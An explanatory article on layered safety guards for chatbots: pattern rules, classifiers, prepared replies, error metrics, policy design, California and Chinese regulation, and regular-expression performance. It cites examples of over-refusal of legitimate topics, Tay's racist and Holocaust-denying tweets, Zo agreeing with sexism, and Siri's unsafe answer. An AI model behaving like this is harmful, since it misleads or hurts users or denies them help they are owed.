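# Layered safety guards for conversational agents: combining classifiers, pattern rules and prepared replies

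## What a layered guard is and how a message passes through it

A layered guard is a set of checks around a chatbot or voice assistant. Most such agents now get their answers from a generative model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a conversation word by word. The model can respond to nearly anything, so nobody can list in advance everything it might produce. The guard, which is outside the model, checks both the user's message and the model's draft answer. If either breaks the operator's rules, the guard can send a reply that people wrote beforehand.

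Each separate check is a guard layer. A layer can pass a message, block it, replace it, or hand it to another layer to decide. A system's guard stack consists of all its layers and the rules for ordering them and combining their verdicts.

### The parts

The pattern layer is the simplest. It compares the text with word lists, regular expressions and small grammars. (A regular expression is a short formula for a set of strings, such as a swear word and its usual misspellings.) A pattern either matches or it doesn't, and a developer can see at once which rule matched. But a rule only finds wording that somebody anticipated.

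Developers build a classifier by collecting messages, labeling them as acceptable or unwanted, and training a model on them. The model gives each new message a score, usually between 0 and 1, for belonging to an unwanted class such as threats or hate speech. Developers then pick a threshold, and the classifier flags any message that scores above it. It can catch phrasings that nobody has listed, but when it misjudges a message, developers can't correct the error by editing a single rule.

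When the guard flags a message, the user typically gets a prepared reply. This may be a persona reply, written in the agent's character, which suits insults and questions about the agent, or an evasive reply, a generic line that declines to engage or changes the subject.

Layers can check the user's message before it reaches the model and the draft answer before it reaches the user. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a guard that does both. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes its parts, which include exact-match word filters, custom regular expressions for sensitive data, content filters for categories such as hate, insults and violence, and topics that the customer forbids. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the service checks the input first. If the input fails, the user gets the customer's preset message,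 and the customer pays nothing for the model's work. If the input passes, the service checks the model's response and, if that fails, either replaces it with a preset message or masks the sensitive part. Blocking the response costs more than blocking the input, because the customer has already paid for the model to write it.

### Three messages through one small stack

In a hypothetical assistant for house and garden questions, a pattern layer checks every user message, and a small classifier scores those that match no pattern. A score above 0.8 blocks the message, and a score between 0.4 and 0.8 sends it to a larger, slower classifier. This handover is an escalation, which means that another layer will decide whether to block the message. One more classifier checks each draft answer together with the question.

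A user asks, "How do I kill the weeds on my patio?" The pattern layer's rule for threats requires "kill" to be followed by a word for a person, so nothing matches, though a bare word list containing "kill" would flag the message. The small classifier scores the message 0.06, and it goes to the model. The model drafts advice about boiling water and a stiff brush, the answer check scores the draft 0.02, and the user gets it unchanged.

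Another user writes, "You are a useless idiot." The message matches a rule in the pattern layer for "you are" followed, within a few words, by an entry from the insult list, so the stack sends a persona reply: "I'd rather keep this friendly. Is there something in the house I can help with?" The reply goes out almost at once because neither the classifiers nor the generative model has run. It needs no answer check, since people approved it when they wrote it.

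The last user asks, "Could you please tell me which cleaning products give off a poisonous gas when they mix?" The message contains no insult or threat, and the pattern layer finds nothing. The small classifier gives it 0.55, which is in the doubtful band, so the message escalates. The larger classifier reads the whole conversation, in which the user has been asking about a moldy bathroom, and gives 0.3. That is below its threshold, so the question goes to the model. This seems right, because a worried parent would use the same words as someone who meant harm. The model's draft answer begins as a warning but goes on to give enough detail to serve as directions. The answer check gives the draft 0.91, so the stack discards it and sends a prepared reply telling the user never to mix cleaning products, to air the room, and to ring the poison helpline if anyone has breathed fumes.

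In this last case the layers that read the question could not have settled the matter, since what was wrong was in the answer.

### From Tay to the Alexa Prize

The standard example of a bot without adequate checks is Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter on March 23, 2016. By the next day it had over 50,000 followers and had sent more than 96,000 tweets, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016). Many of the tweets were racist or sexist, and Microsoft took the bot offline after about 16 hours. Two days after the launch, Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, wrote that the company was "deeply sorry" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "Instigator (Tay) effect" for any case in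 which a system itself generates harmful content.

Tay, often described as unguarded, apparently did give safe stock answers on a few heated subjects, including the death of Eric Garner at the hands of New York police, but it had no guard for the rest. Many of its worst tweets came from users who told it to repeat a sentence. A decent filter on incoming messages would have helped there, because the offensive text was in the request. But when somebody asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. No sensible filter would block that question, so only a check on the draft answer could have stopped the reply.

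Six months later, in September 2016, Amazon announced the Alexa Prize, a competition in which university teams built "socialbots" for open-ended conversation and Amazon made them available to its customers. *Conversational AI* (Ram, Gabriel and colleagues, 2018) describes the first round. A customer said "Alexa, let's chat", got one of the bots without learning which, and could rate the conversation from one to five stars at the end. Amazon turned the speech into text and the reply back into speech. Each team handled everything in between, including where to put a filter. The bots had over 40,000 hours of conversation in that round, and over 240,000 hours in the third, according to *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Third Alexa Prize*. Because the teams also published how their systems worked, the competition left an unusually open record of guards handling real traffic.

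The teams needed guards partly because most of them drew material from sources such as Reddit and Twitter, which contain a lot of offensive text, as Khatri, Pan and colleagues (2018) note in *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems*. In the first round, Amazon encouraged teams to filter broadly and monitored the output. If it found a profane or offensive response, it switched the bot off for at least six hours. The fifth round had stricter conditions. Amazon's *SocialBot Grand Challenge Rules* required each bot to pass certification before even Amazon's employees could try it. According to Johnston, Flagg and colleagues (2023) in *Advancing Open Domain Dialog*, the certification tested whether a bot could filter its responses and deal properly with inappropriate and sensitive topics. The rules also allowed Amazon to suspend or disqualify a bot for offensive responses.

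The teams put their checks in different places. Khatri and colleagues report that three of the 2018 bots, Slugbot, Iris and Fantom, ran a profanity checker just before returning a reply. Another, Alana, used a classifier to detect abuse in what the user said, and tried to change the subject when it found any.

Two systems from 2023 show how a guard's position matters. Both collect candidate replies from several response generators and then rank them. *Athena 3.0*, by Fan, Bowden and colleagues, places the profanity checker in the response builder, which runs after ranking. The checker therefore has only one reply to read, but the other candidates have already been discarded. *THAURUS*, by Estecha-Garitagoitia, Rodríguez-Cantelar and colleagues, describes guards before and after response generation. Classifiers read the user's message before most of the language processing begins, and catch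 things like requests for medical or investment advice and attempts to provoke the bot. Later, the dialogue manager drops unsuitable candidates before ranking the rest, and it uses a prepared reply only if it can select nothing. This means checking more text on every turn, but the user can still get a real answer when one candidate is unsuitable.

Later research often reduces the layered guard to two stages, a generative model and one safety classifier that substitutes a prepared reply when it is triggered. Xu and colleagues tested this version in 2020.

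### Counting hits and misses

To say whether a guard is any good, people label a sample of messages by hand and compare their labels with the guard's flags. Here are invented counts for 1,000 messages:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Acceptable | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of unwanted messages that the guard flags (40 of 50, or 80%). Precision is the share of flagged messages that are unwanted (40 of 59, or about 68%). The false positive rate is the share of acceptable messages that the guard flags (19 of 950, or 2%). Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor guide here because a guard that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate on this sample.

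Almost a third of the flags in the table are mistakes, even though the false positive rate is only 2%. With the same recall and false positive rate, that share depends on how common unwanted messages are. If only 10 messages in 1,000 are unwanted, the guard flags 8 of them along with about 20 acceptable ones, and precision falls to 29%. If 200 are unwanted, precision rises to 91%. Precision measured on one service is therefore a poor guide to precision on another. Dinan and colleagues cite an estimate that between 5% and 30% of what users say to conversational systems is abusive. On Thaurus, an off-the-shelf toxicity classifier labeled almost 20% of turns as toxic, but that figure includes false positives.

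False alarms matter to users. When the Thaurus team read conversations that had set off the guard, they found many people who only wanted to voice an opinion, or whose strong words were about somebody else, not the bot. Most bots responded to such messages by shutting down the subject.

Lowering the threshold flags more messages of every kind, which raises both recall and the false positive rate. Word lists involve a similar trade-off. Ram and colleagues found that a broad list had poor precision and a carefully chosen one had poor recall. They report that their classifiers detected profanity with more than 97% accuracy at 90% recall. For insults, accuracy was 93% but recall was only 40%, so the classifiers missed six insults in ten, presumably because insults often contain no bad word.

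Suppose that two layers each have the recall and false positive rate from the table, that a flag from either one is enough, and that their errors are independent. Then both miss only 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of unwanted messages, so joint recall is 96%. The false positive rate nearly doubles, from 2% to just under 4%. The real gain is usually smaller because assuming independence is optimistic: a message that is hard for one layer tends to be hard for the next, especially if both learned from similar data.

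In a cascade, as in the household example, a fast layer checks every message and sends only some of them to a slower one. If the small classifier takes 15 milliseconds, the large one takes 400, and 5% of messages escalate, the average check takes 15 + 0.05 × 400 = 35 milliseconds, though each escalated message takes 415. The slower layer never sees the messages that the fast layer confidently passes, so if one of those is harmful, only the answer check can still catch it.

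### Coverage, latency and maintainability

A designer of such a stack is always exchanging three quantities against one another.

Coverage is the share of what the operator wants to stop that the stack actually stops, across all the subjects and wordings that come up. It is similar to recall, but recall is measured on a sample, which can leave out whole kinds of unwanted message. Khatri and colleagues, whose own word list had about 800 entries, name coverage as a difficulty for word lists, along with sarcasm, cultural differences and remarks that are offensive only in context. A guard that blocked every message would have full coverage, so coverage is useful only when the false positive rate is tolerable.

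Latency is the time between the user's message and the reply, and here especially the part the guard adds. Fan and colleagues found a strong correlation between quick responses and user satisfaction, so they chose a small model. The Thaurus team set a limit of 2.5 seconds for questions of fact. One model took 0.7 seconds on average and they capped the other at 1.5, which left 0.3 seconds for any delays. A topic classifier in the same system took 39 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card. By these figures, 0.3 seconds is enough for perhaps seven such checks in a row, but not for another generative model. Running checks in parallel, as AWS does with its input policies, reduces the wait from the sum of all the checks to roughly the time of the slowest one.

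Maintainability is how little work it takes to keep the stack correct as slang, news, the product and the underlying model change. Someone has to find which layer made a mistake, fix it, and check that the fix broke nothing else. Buying a guard doesn't remove this work. AWS advises customers to keep testing because it automatically updates the models behind its filters, which can change how a guard behaves even when the customer has changed nothing. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* also describes a detect mode, in which the guard reports what it finds but takes no action, so a team can count false positives before they affect users.

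Nearly every change to a stack improves one of coverage, speed and ease of maintenance but worsens another. Two hundred new insult patterns add coverage and hardly any delay, but someone has to maintain them. A large classifier could replace most of them and catch wordings they miss. It would be slower, though, and correcting a single error might require new labeled examples and retraining. Dropping the check on draft answers would save time on every message and leave one layer fewer to maintain, but Tay's answer about the Holocaust would then be sent to the user.

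## Deciding what to catch and what should happen then

Nobody can measure a guard's coverage until the operator has decided what the guard should stop. That decision belongs in a written policy, which sorts messages into categories and gives each category an action. Six actions are enough for most chatbots:

- answer normally
- answer with care, for instance by giving general facts about a medicine but no dose
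- redirect, by offering another subject or declining to share the user's view
- refuse
- give crisis help, such as a helpline number
- end the conversation

The layers only carry out a policy that the team has to set. A classifier's score may show that a message is probably about suicide, but a student writing an essay on suicide rates needs a different response from someone in danger, and choosing a threshold doesn't determine what either response should be. If the team never decides, developers do so by accident when they connect every flag to the same evasive reply, and the bot then changes the subject whether someone is swearing at it or thinking of suicide.

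The policy also depends on the audience. Dinan and colleagues' examples of harmful output include "Santa Claus is definitely dead", which an early version of the Alana socialbot read out from a Washington Post article. Most adults would laugh, but the sentence could upset a child who heard it from a speaker in the family kitchen. No general-purpose toxicity filter would have stopped it.

### Causing offense, agreeing with it, and giving bad advice

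Dinan and colleagues classify failures by the bot's part in the harm. Besides the instigator effect, named after Tay, they describe two others.

In the yea-sayer effect, also called the ELIZA effect, the bot goes along with something harmful the user said. The second name comes from the 1960s program ELIZA, which repeated users' own words back to them. When researchers told Microsoft's chatbot Zo that women exaggerate their problems at work, it replied "Heck women:(".

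The impostor effect occurs when a conversational agent gives unsafe advice and someone's safety depends on that advice. In one test of voice assistants, a participant told Siri they were taking OxyContin, a strong opioid, for back pain and asked how many drinks they could have that evening. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the participant concluded that drinking was fine until then. The researchers rated the potential harm as death, even though Siri had only confirmed an alarm.

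These failures need different remedies. Cleaner training data can reduce the offense a model produces unprompted, but Dinan and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained on filtered data was less offensive and still responded badly to abuse. A system has to recognize what kind of situation it is in to avoid agreeing with hate or giving dangerous advice. People will also disagree about some of these failures more than others. Offense is partly subjective and cultural norms affect what counts as agreeing with hate, while bad advice often does physical harm that anyone can measure.

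The three are not a complete policy. Dinan and colleagues deliberately leave out other problems, such as leaks of personal information and unequal performance for different groups of users.

### Replies that are unsafe only in context

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, examine in more detail the replies that look harmless on their own, and list six kinds. The table uses their examples and adds a last column showing what a filter could learn from the user's message alone.

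| Kind of reply | Example | Warning sign in the user's message |
|---|---|---|
| Offending the user | Answering "Aren't you?" to a user who calls the bot a troll | An insult |
| Risk ignorance | Calling suicide a good option when a user asks whether it is the only way out | Mention of suicide |
| Unauthorized expertise | Telling a user who asks about pneumonia that a symptom may lead to death | A medical question, harmless in itself |
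| Toxicity agreement | Agreeing with a user who applauds violence | Praise of violence |
| Biased opinion | Guessing that the people of Cape Verde are lazy when a user mentions flying over it | None |
| Sensitive topic continuation | Telling a user who asks about Donald Trump that he is a liar | A political topic |

A filter that reads only the bot's reply should miss nearly all of these. Sun and colleagues built their dataset, DiaSafety, from replies that annotators judged safe when they saw them alone. Annotators then judged each reply again alongside the user's message, which produced about 11,000 labeled pairs covering the first five kinds. Existing tools such as Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer, did badly on them. Because the team had selected the examples to get past such tools, these results don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary traffic. The team also tested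 three chatbots of the time, Blenderbot, DialoGPT and Plato-2, and found that all three had more trouble with context-sensitive failures than with openly offensive ones.

A filter on the user's message does better, because in most of the six kinds the message contains some warning sign. But the sign only shows that a bad reply is possible. A guard that blocks every message mentioning suicide prevents kind replies as well as terrible ones. And in the Cape Verde example, there is nothing to detect until the reply arrives. So the guard needs to check the message and draft reply together. Sun and colleagues recommend running an ordinary toxicity check on the reply, then a second classifier on the pair.

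Some of these kinds are much easier to detect than others. The team trained one classifier to spot phrases that offer medical advice, for unauthorized expertise, and another to spot expressions of agreement, for toxicity agreement. In samples of 200, more than 92% of these automatic labels were correct. The team found few such patterns for offending the user, risk ignorance and biased opinion, so three people labeled every example and a majority vote decided the label. A team with a limited labeling budget will probably need to spend most of it on these last three kinds.

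### Inappropriate without a toxic word

Even a polite message can cause trouble because of its subject. Skoltech's *Neural model seeks ‘inappropriateness’ to reduce chatbot awkwardness* (2021) describes a project by that Moscow research university and the phone company Mobile TeleSystems. The researchers used recommendations from the company's public relations and legal officers to list 18 sensitive topics, including politics, religion, sexual minorities, suicide and crime. They call a message inappropriate if it is on a sensitive topic and could frustrate the reader and damage the speaker's reputation. Alexander Panchenko, the senior author, gives the example of a chatbot that politely and helpfully discusses the best ways to commit suicide.

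Russian speakers labeled messages in two rounds. In the first, they picked out those on sensitive topics. In the second, they judged whether each such message would harm the company's reputation. A classifier trained on their answers agreed with the labelers in 89% of cases. Its precision would presumably be lower on live traffic, where inappropriate messages are rarer than in that preselected collection.

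Protecting a company's reputation is different from preventing harm to its users, and the two aims can conflict. A phone company loses little if its support bot won't discuss religion. But if the bot gives a suicidal customer a bland refusal, the company may avoid embarrassment for the moment while the customer gets no help. An operator who borrows a list of categories should therefore find out whom its makers meant to protect.

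### A policy for a companion bot

Here is a possible policy for a hypothetical companion bot that adults use for everyday conversation and company. The costs are judgments and are relative to one another.

| Category | Where to check | Action | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | User's message with recent turns; draft answer | Give crisis help and keep talking | Very high | Low |
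| Sexual talk with a user who may be a minor | Whole conversation and account details; draft answer | Refuse; end the conversation if it continues | Very high | Medium |
| Directions for violence or poisoning | User's message; draft answer | Refuse | Very high | Medium |
| Medical, legal or financial advice | Message and draft together | Answer with care | High | Medium |
| Hate or slurs from the bot | Draft answer | Discard the draft and redirect | High | Low |
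| Hateful remarks that invite agreement | Message and draft together | Redirect without agreeing | Medium | Medium |
| Insults to the bot | User's message | Redirect with a persona reply; end the conversation after repeated abuse | Low | Medium |
| Politics and religion | Message and draft together | Answer with care, giving facts and several views | Low | High |

Everything else gets a normal answer. That includes swearing about one's boss, the sort of message that caused false alarms on Thaurus.

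The people who build the classifiers can use the cost columns to decide which mistakes to tolerate. A single threshold for all eight categories would be badly wrong for most of them. Suppose the team considers one missed crisis as bad as 50 needless helpline messages. Extra flags are then worth having as long as at least one in 51 is right, a precision of about 2%. For politics, if a needless interruption is twice as bad as a miss, extra flags are worth having only when more than two-thirds of them are right.

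A false alarm still does a little harm. A user who complains that the heat is killing them can ignore one helpline number, but will stop reading it if it appears every day.

### What California requires

Laws now determine a few of the entries in such a table. California's governor approved SB 243 on October 13, 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* lists it, with New York's S-3008C, among the first laws on companion chatbots. *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines these as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It exempts bots used only for customer service, video-game characters that can't leave the subject of the game or discuss matters such as mental health, and smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotions. The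 bill sets no start date, so it took effect on January 1, 2026, under California's usual rule.

Its central duty concerns the first row of the table. An operator may not let a companion bot engage with users without a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line, and the operator must publish details of the protocol online. In practice, the operator needs one check to detect suicidal thoughts in users' messages and another to block harmful replies.

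From July 1, 2027, operators must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many referrals they made, and describe their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation. They must measure suicidal ideation by "evidence-based methods", but the law doesn't specify those methods or set a minimum recall or a maximum false positive rate. The yearly count will be hard to interpret because it goes up both when more users are in distress and when an operator lowers its threshold. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

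SB 243 also has rules for users known to be minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. SB 1119, which the governor signed on September 10, 2026, replaces them. According to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026), it is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after interacting with ChatGPT. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) keeps the crisis protocol for users of all ages and adds stricter duties toward children from July 1, 2027. Since the old rules for minors appear to lapse on January 1, there may be a six-month gap.

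SB 1119 lists 14 things that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent a bot from doing with a child, and this list is the most demanding part of the bill for designers of guards. Some items are familiar, like encouraging self-harm. Others are expressing romantic interest, encouraging the child to rely on the bot for emotional support, and flattering the child out of proportion to the context. No word list will catch these, and a classifier that reads one exchange at a time may not either, because a compliment that is fine once can be excessive the twentieth time. The bot also must not claim to be conscious or human, which limits what a persona reply can contain.

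The law also requires crisis help beyond the conversation. If an operator determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked, provided this doesn't put the child at risk of serious harm, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line.

### What China's standard requires

China's rules are much more specific about the tools. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, released TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) on February 29, 2024. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed. The title page of the Chinese text, SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), gives April 25, 2025 as the date of issue and November 1, 2025 as the start date. (SAMR is the State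 Administration for Market Regulation, one of the two issuing bodies.)

Both versions list 31 risks. Eight come under "socialist core values" and range from subversion to pornography, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The other 14 cover commercial violations, individual rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in fields like medicine. The English translation, SAMR's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), gives these minimum sizes:

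| Tool | Minimum size | Coverage | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | 200 for each core-values risk, 100 for each kind of discrimination | Weekly |
| Test questions for generated content | 2,000 | All 31 risks | Monthly |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 20 for each of the same 17 risks | Monthly |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 20 for each of a list of subjects, including China's political system, history, gender and health | Monthly |

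Classifiers must cover all 31 risks.

The figures are the same in both versions, but the 2024 version has them in the main text, while the 2025 standard puts them in an appendix marked as reference material, among the preparations for a safety assessment. The 2025 standard therefore does not require every chatbot to run a live filter of 10,000 words. Its main text does require operators to check user input with "keywords, classification models, and other means", but it does not specify the size of the keyword list.

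The main text also covers ending the conversation. Under the 2024 document, operators were to take measures such as suspending service after three unwanted inputs in a row or five in a day. The 2025 standard lets each operator choose the number, as long as it tells users.

The standard also requires at least 90% of sampled model output to be free of all 31 risks. It defines model output as text that nothing else has processed, so a guard that repairs bad answers can protect users but can't help the model reach 90%.

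The standard also limits refusals. The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal or "unhealthy" content, and it must answer all the rest. In 2024 TC260 required a model, in samples of at least 300 questions, to refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A bot that changed the subject whenever Chinese history came up would fail. The answers are still restricted, however, since harming the national image is one of the 31 risks.

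### When avoiding a topic does harm

The limit on refusals responds to a common objection to guards, that avoiding whole topics silences legitimate talk. If a companion bot redirected every message about a topic on the Skoltech list, a gay user couldn't mention a date, and someone whose brother had died by suicide couldn't talk about him. Users for whom these subjects are part of ordinary life would lose the most. A topic classifier, like the one Xu and colleagues built in 2020, can't prevent this by itself because it detects only the subject, not what the user wants to say about it. Skoltech also acknowledges that discussing the 18 topics isn't inherently unacceptable, and that the list only marks where a company's bot needs particular attention.

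A flag needn't lead to a refusal. Sun and colleagues' definition of sensitive topic continuation treats a reply as unsafe if it continues the topic and expresses a view or preference, so a factual answer is allowed. Similarly, the prohibitions in SB 1119 don't stop a bot from giving children age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect or bullying.

A softer action also makes an imprecise classifier more useful. Suppose only a third of the flags for politics are correct. If every flag leads to a refusal, two in three flagged users are refused for no reason. If it leads to a factual answer with several points of view, the wrongly flagged users lose very little, and the operator can keep using the classifier.

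A careful answer comes from the generative model, which the guard exists to check, so the draft still needs checking. In some categories, even a partial answer is unsafe, since half the directions for making a poison may be enough. And a user who asks what the bot thinks about abortion and gets a neutral survey of opinions may well feel politely refused. Sun and colleagues left sensitive topics out of their dataset because what counts as sensitive varies so much between regions, cultures and individuals. An operator with users in several countries will probably need more than one version of the politics row.

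## Writing the pattern layer: word lists, regular expressions and grammars

Some rows of a policy depend almost entirely on wording. People who want a bot to stop, or who ask whether it is a robot, mostly use a few stock phrases, and a developer can write down the most common ones in an afternoon.

A pattern layer usually cleans up the text, looks for listed words, tries regular expressions, and finally tries grammars, which are rules with slots that any of several words can fill. Mistakes in one step affect later ones, since a grammar can't find a word that the clean-up has turned into something else.

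### Cleaning up the text

A computer treats "Stop", "STOP" and "stoooop" as different strings. Normalization converts such variants to one form, so a developer only has to list that form. A typical routine converts everything to lower case, replaces accented letters and look-alikes from other alphabets with plain ones, deletes invisible characters and reduces repeated spaces to one. Some users deliberately misspell words to get past a filter. Normalization undoes the most common of these misspellings, but people keep finding new ones.

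Normalizing text before matching destroys information. Converting to lower case merges "US" with "us" and "Polish" with "polish". Deleting apostrophes turns "he'll" into "hell", which is on many lists of mild swear words. Repeated letters are the hardest to handle. If the software cuts every run to a single letter, "stoooop" becomes "stop", but "good" becomes "god". If it cuts runs to two letters, "good" survives, but "stoooop" becomes "stoop". A workable compromise is to look up both shortened forms, but only when the user typed the same letter three or more times in a row, which almost no English word requires. The software should also keep the original message for the generative model and for anyone who later has to find out why a rule matched.

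In voice assistants, the speech recognizer does part of this work. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Paranjape, See and colleagues, 2020) describes Chirpy Cardinal, Stanford's socialbot in the 2019 Alexa Prize. Amazon's speech recognizer sent it lower-case text with no punctuation, which suits a word list. But because the text had no question marks, the team had to train a separate classifier to identify questions.

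### From one word to a small grammar

Suppose the developers of the companion bot want to recognize when a user wants to end the conversation. Their simplest rule flags any message containing the string "stop". This catches "please stop", but also "my brother Christopher". Programmers call this the Scunthorpe problem, after an English town whose name contains an obscene word.

The usual remedy is to split the message into tokens (here, words) and flag only a token that is exactly "stop". The rule then no longer matches the "stop" inside "Christopher", but it still flags "the bus stop was flooded", and it now misses "stopit" typed without a space.

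A regular expression can describe the whole message:

`^(please )?(stop|quit|exit)( talking| chatting)?( now| please)?$`

The first and last symbols mark the start and end of the message, the vertical bar separates alternatives, and a question mark makes the group before it optional. The message about the bus stop no longer triggers the rule. But the expression allows no other words, so it misses "ok I think we should stop", which the cruder rules caught.

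A grammar gives names to sets of interchangeable words, often called synonym classes, and builds rules out of the names. Parentheses here mark the optional parts:

```
request = i want to | can we | could you | let's | please
stop    = stop | quit | exit | finish
talk    = talking | chatting
ending  = now | please
topic   = any one to four words

end chat   : (request) stop (talk) (ending)
drop topic : (request) stop talk about topic
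```

The first rule covers 216 wordings, including some that nobody would say. The second has an open slot that captures the topic. It extracts "football" from "please stop talking about football", so the bot can drop that subject and keep talking. But an open slot can also capture words that aren't a topic, such as "me like that" in "stop talking about me like that".

Here is how the four versions handle some deliberately awkward messages, after normalization:

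| Message | User wants to end? | Letters | Whole word | Expression | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | Yes | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| quit | Yes | Pass | Pass | Flag | Flag |
| can we stop chatting | Yes | Flag | Flag | Pass | Flag |
| ok i think we should stop | Yes | Flag | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| i have to go now | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| my brother christopher | No | Flag | Pass | Pass | Pass |
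| the bus stop was flooded | No | Flag | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| i want to quit (about smoking) | No | Pass | Pass | Pass | Flag |
| stop (answering "What does a red light mean?") | No | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag |

The letter search gets four of the nine right, and each of the others gets five. On ordinary traffic the expression and the grammar would probably do much better than the single word, because people mention bus stops more often than they write messages meant to trick a rule. Still, each version fixes some mistakes and introduces others. None of them can handle the last row, because its message is the same as in the first row and only the bot's question differs.

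Chirpy Cardinal used hand-written regular expressions for a closely related task, recognizing which subjects a user did or didn't want to discuss. One message can contain both preferences, as in "i don't want to talk about movies any more let's chat about you". The team chose regular expressions for their high precision.

The same team used a pattern with slots to collect opinions for the bot to repeat. They searched Twitter for sentences of the form "i love TOPIC because REASON", allowing other words in place of "love", from "adore" to "hate", and collected 900,000 tweets. The pattern couldn't determine whether a sentence was fit for a bot to say, so team members approved 1,012 of the reasons by hand, on 109 uncontroversial topics such as animals and food.

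### How the matching runs

Comparing a message with thousands of listed strings one at a time wastes computation. Alfred Aho and Margaret Corasick published the standard solution in 1975. Their algorithm merges the strings into a single tree, in which strings that begin alike share a branch, and follows the tree letter by letter as it reads the message. When no branch matches the next letter, the algorithm jumps to the point in the tree for the longest ending of what it has just read that also begins a listed string, so it doesn't have to reread any of the message.

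Suppose the list contains "stop" and "top score", and the message is "nonstop scores". The algorithm reports "stop" when it reaches the p. The next character is a space, which doesn't continue any listed string starting with "stop". But the last three letters, "top", could begin "top score", so the algorithm switches to that branch and reports the second match when it reaches the e. Because it reads each letter only once, a library of 10,000 keywords, the size given in China's standard, needs more memory than a list of ten but hardly more time. Both matches are false alarms of the Christopher kind, so the software must also check that each match begins and ends at a word boundary.

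Regular expressions need a more general program, called an engine, and there are two main designs. A backtracking engine tries one way of fitting the expression to the text and, if that fails, returns to its last choice and tries the next option. A finite-automaton engine reads each character once and keeps track of every position in the expression it could have reached. For a given expression, its running time grows in proportion to the length of the text.

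Cox (2007), in *Regular Expression Matching Can Be Simple And Fast*, timed a backtracking engine and a simple automaton engine on an expression chosen to be difficult. Perl, which backtracks, took over 60 seconds on a 29-character string, while the automaton engine took 20 microseconds. Cox acknowledges that backtracking is fast enough for most expressions.

A developer can write a bad expression quite innocently. Say the bot should laugh along when a message is nothing but laughter. To allow for sloppy typing, the developer writes `^(ha|h|a)+$`, where the plus sign means "one or more times". A user then sends "haha lol". The engine can read "haha" in four ways:

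- ha, ha
- ha, h, a
- h, a, ha
- h, a, h, a

None of these readings gets past the space, so a backtracking engine tries all four before it reports no match. Every further "ha" doubles the number of readings, so thirty of them produce 2³⁰, or more than a billion. At 50 million readings a second, the user who typed thirty would wait about 21 seconds, and one who typed 35 would wait over 11 minutes. An automaton engine would need about 60 steps for the thirty in the first message, one for each letter. The expression `^[ha]+$`, where the brackets mean "either of these letters", accepts the same messages but can read each of them in only one way, so it is safe in either kind of engine.

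Which kind of regular expression engine a team gets depends on its programming language. Bhuiyan, Çakar and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed the standard engines of nine languages and rated only those of Rust and Go as safe. Python's had no defense against stalling, not even a time limit. JavaScript's Node.js and Microsoft's .NET each include a linear-time engine, but developers have to switch it on. The other four had partial defenses.

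The linear-time engines can't handle backreferences, which match a second copy of whatever an earlier part of the expression matched, or lookarounds, which make a match depend on the neighboring text ("stop", unless "bus" comes before it). A guard can usually manage without either. For example, it can match "stop" but exclude "bus stop" with two plain expressions and a line of ordinary code.

Capping message length helps in mild cases. If the time grows with the square of the length, a message of 1,000 characters takes about a million steps, which a computer finishes almost at once. A cap doesn't help with the laughter expression, because 60 letters are enough to stall it.

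A limit on matching time or steps prevents stalls, but the guard then needs a rule for handling unfinished matches. In *Regular Expression Denial of Service Induced by Backreferences*, Liu, Çakar and colleagues (2026) tested the rules of Snort, a system that inspects network traffic for attacks. With suitable traffic, they could delay checking a rule by 0.6 to 1.2 seconds. They could also make the engine reach its step limit and stop, so that Snort never raised the alert. A chatbot's guard would have the same weakness if it treated an unfinished match as a pass. It is safer to send the message to a classifier.

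Slow regular expressions have taken large websites offline by accident, but Bhuiyan and colleagues knew of no publicly described attack that exploited one. A chatbot team is also more likely to face a careless rule that a user triggers by accident than a deliberate attack.

### What patterns do well

A pattern always produces the same result on the same text, and a developer can trace a mistake to its rule and correct it within minutes. These qualities matter most where the wording is predictable and the right response is known in advance.

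Requests to stop are the clearest case. Chirpy Cardinal ended the conversation when a user said "stop" or "exit". For vaguer remarks such as "do you just keep talking", it combined regular expressions with a classifier's label and asked whether the user wanted to leave. The same question would suit "I want to quit" from the table. If the user meant cigarettes, the question would seem odd, but the bot wouldn't have ended the conversation with someone who was asking for support.

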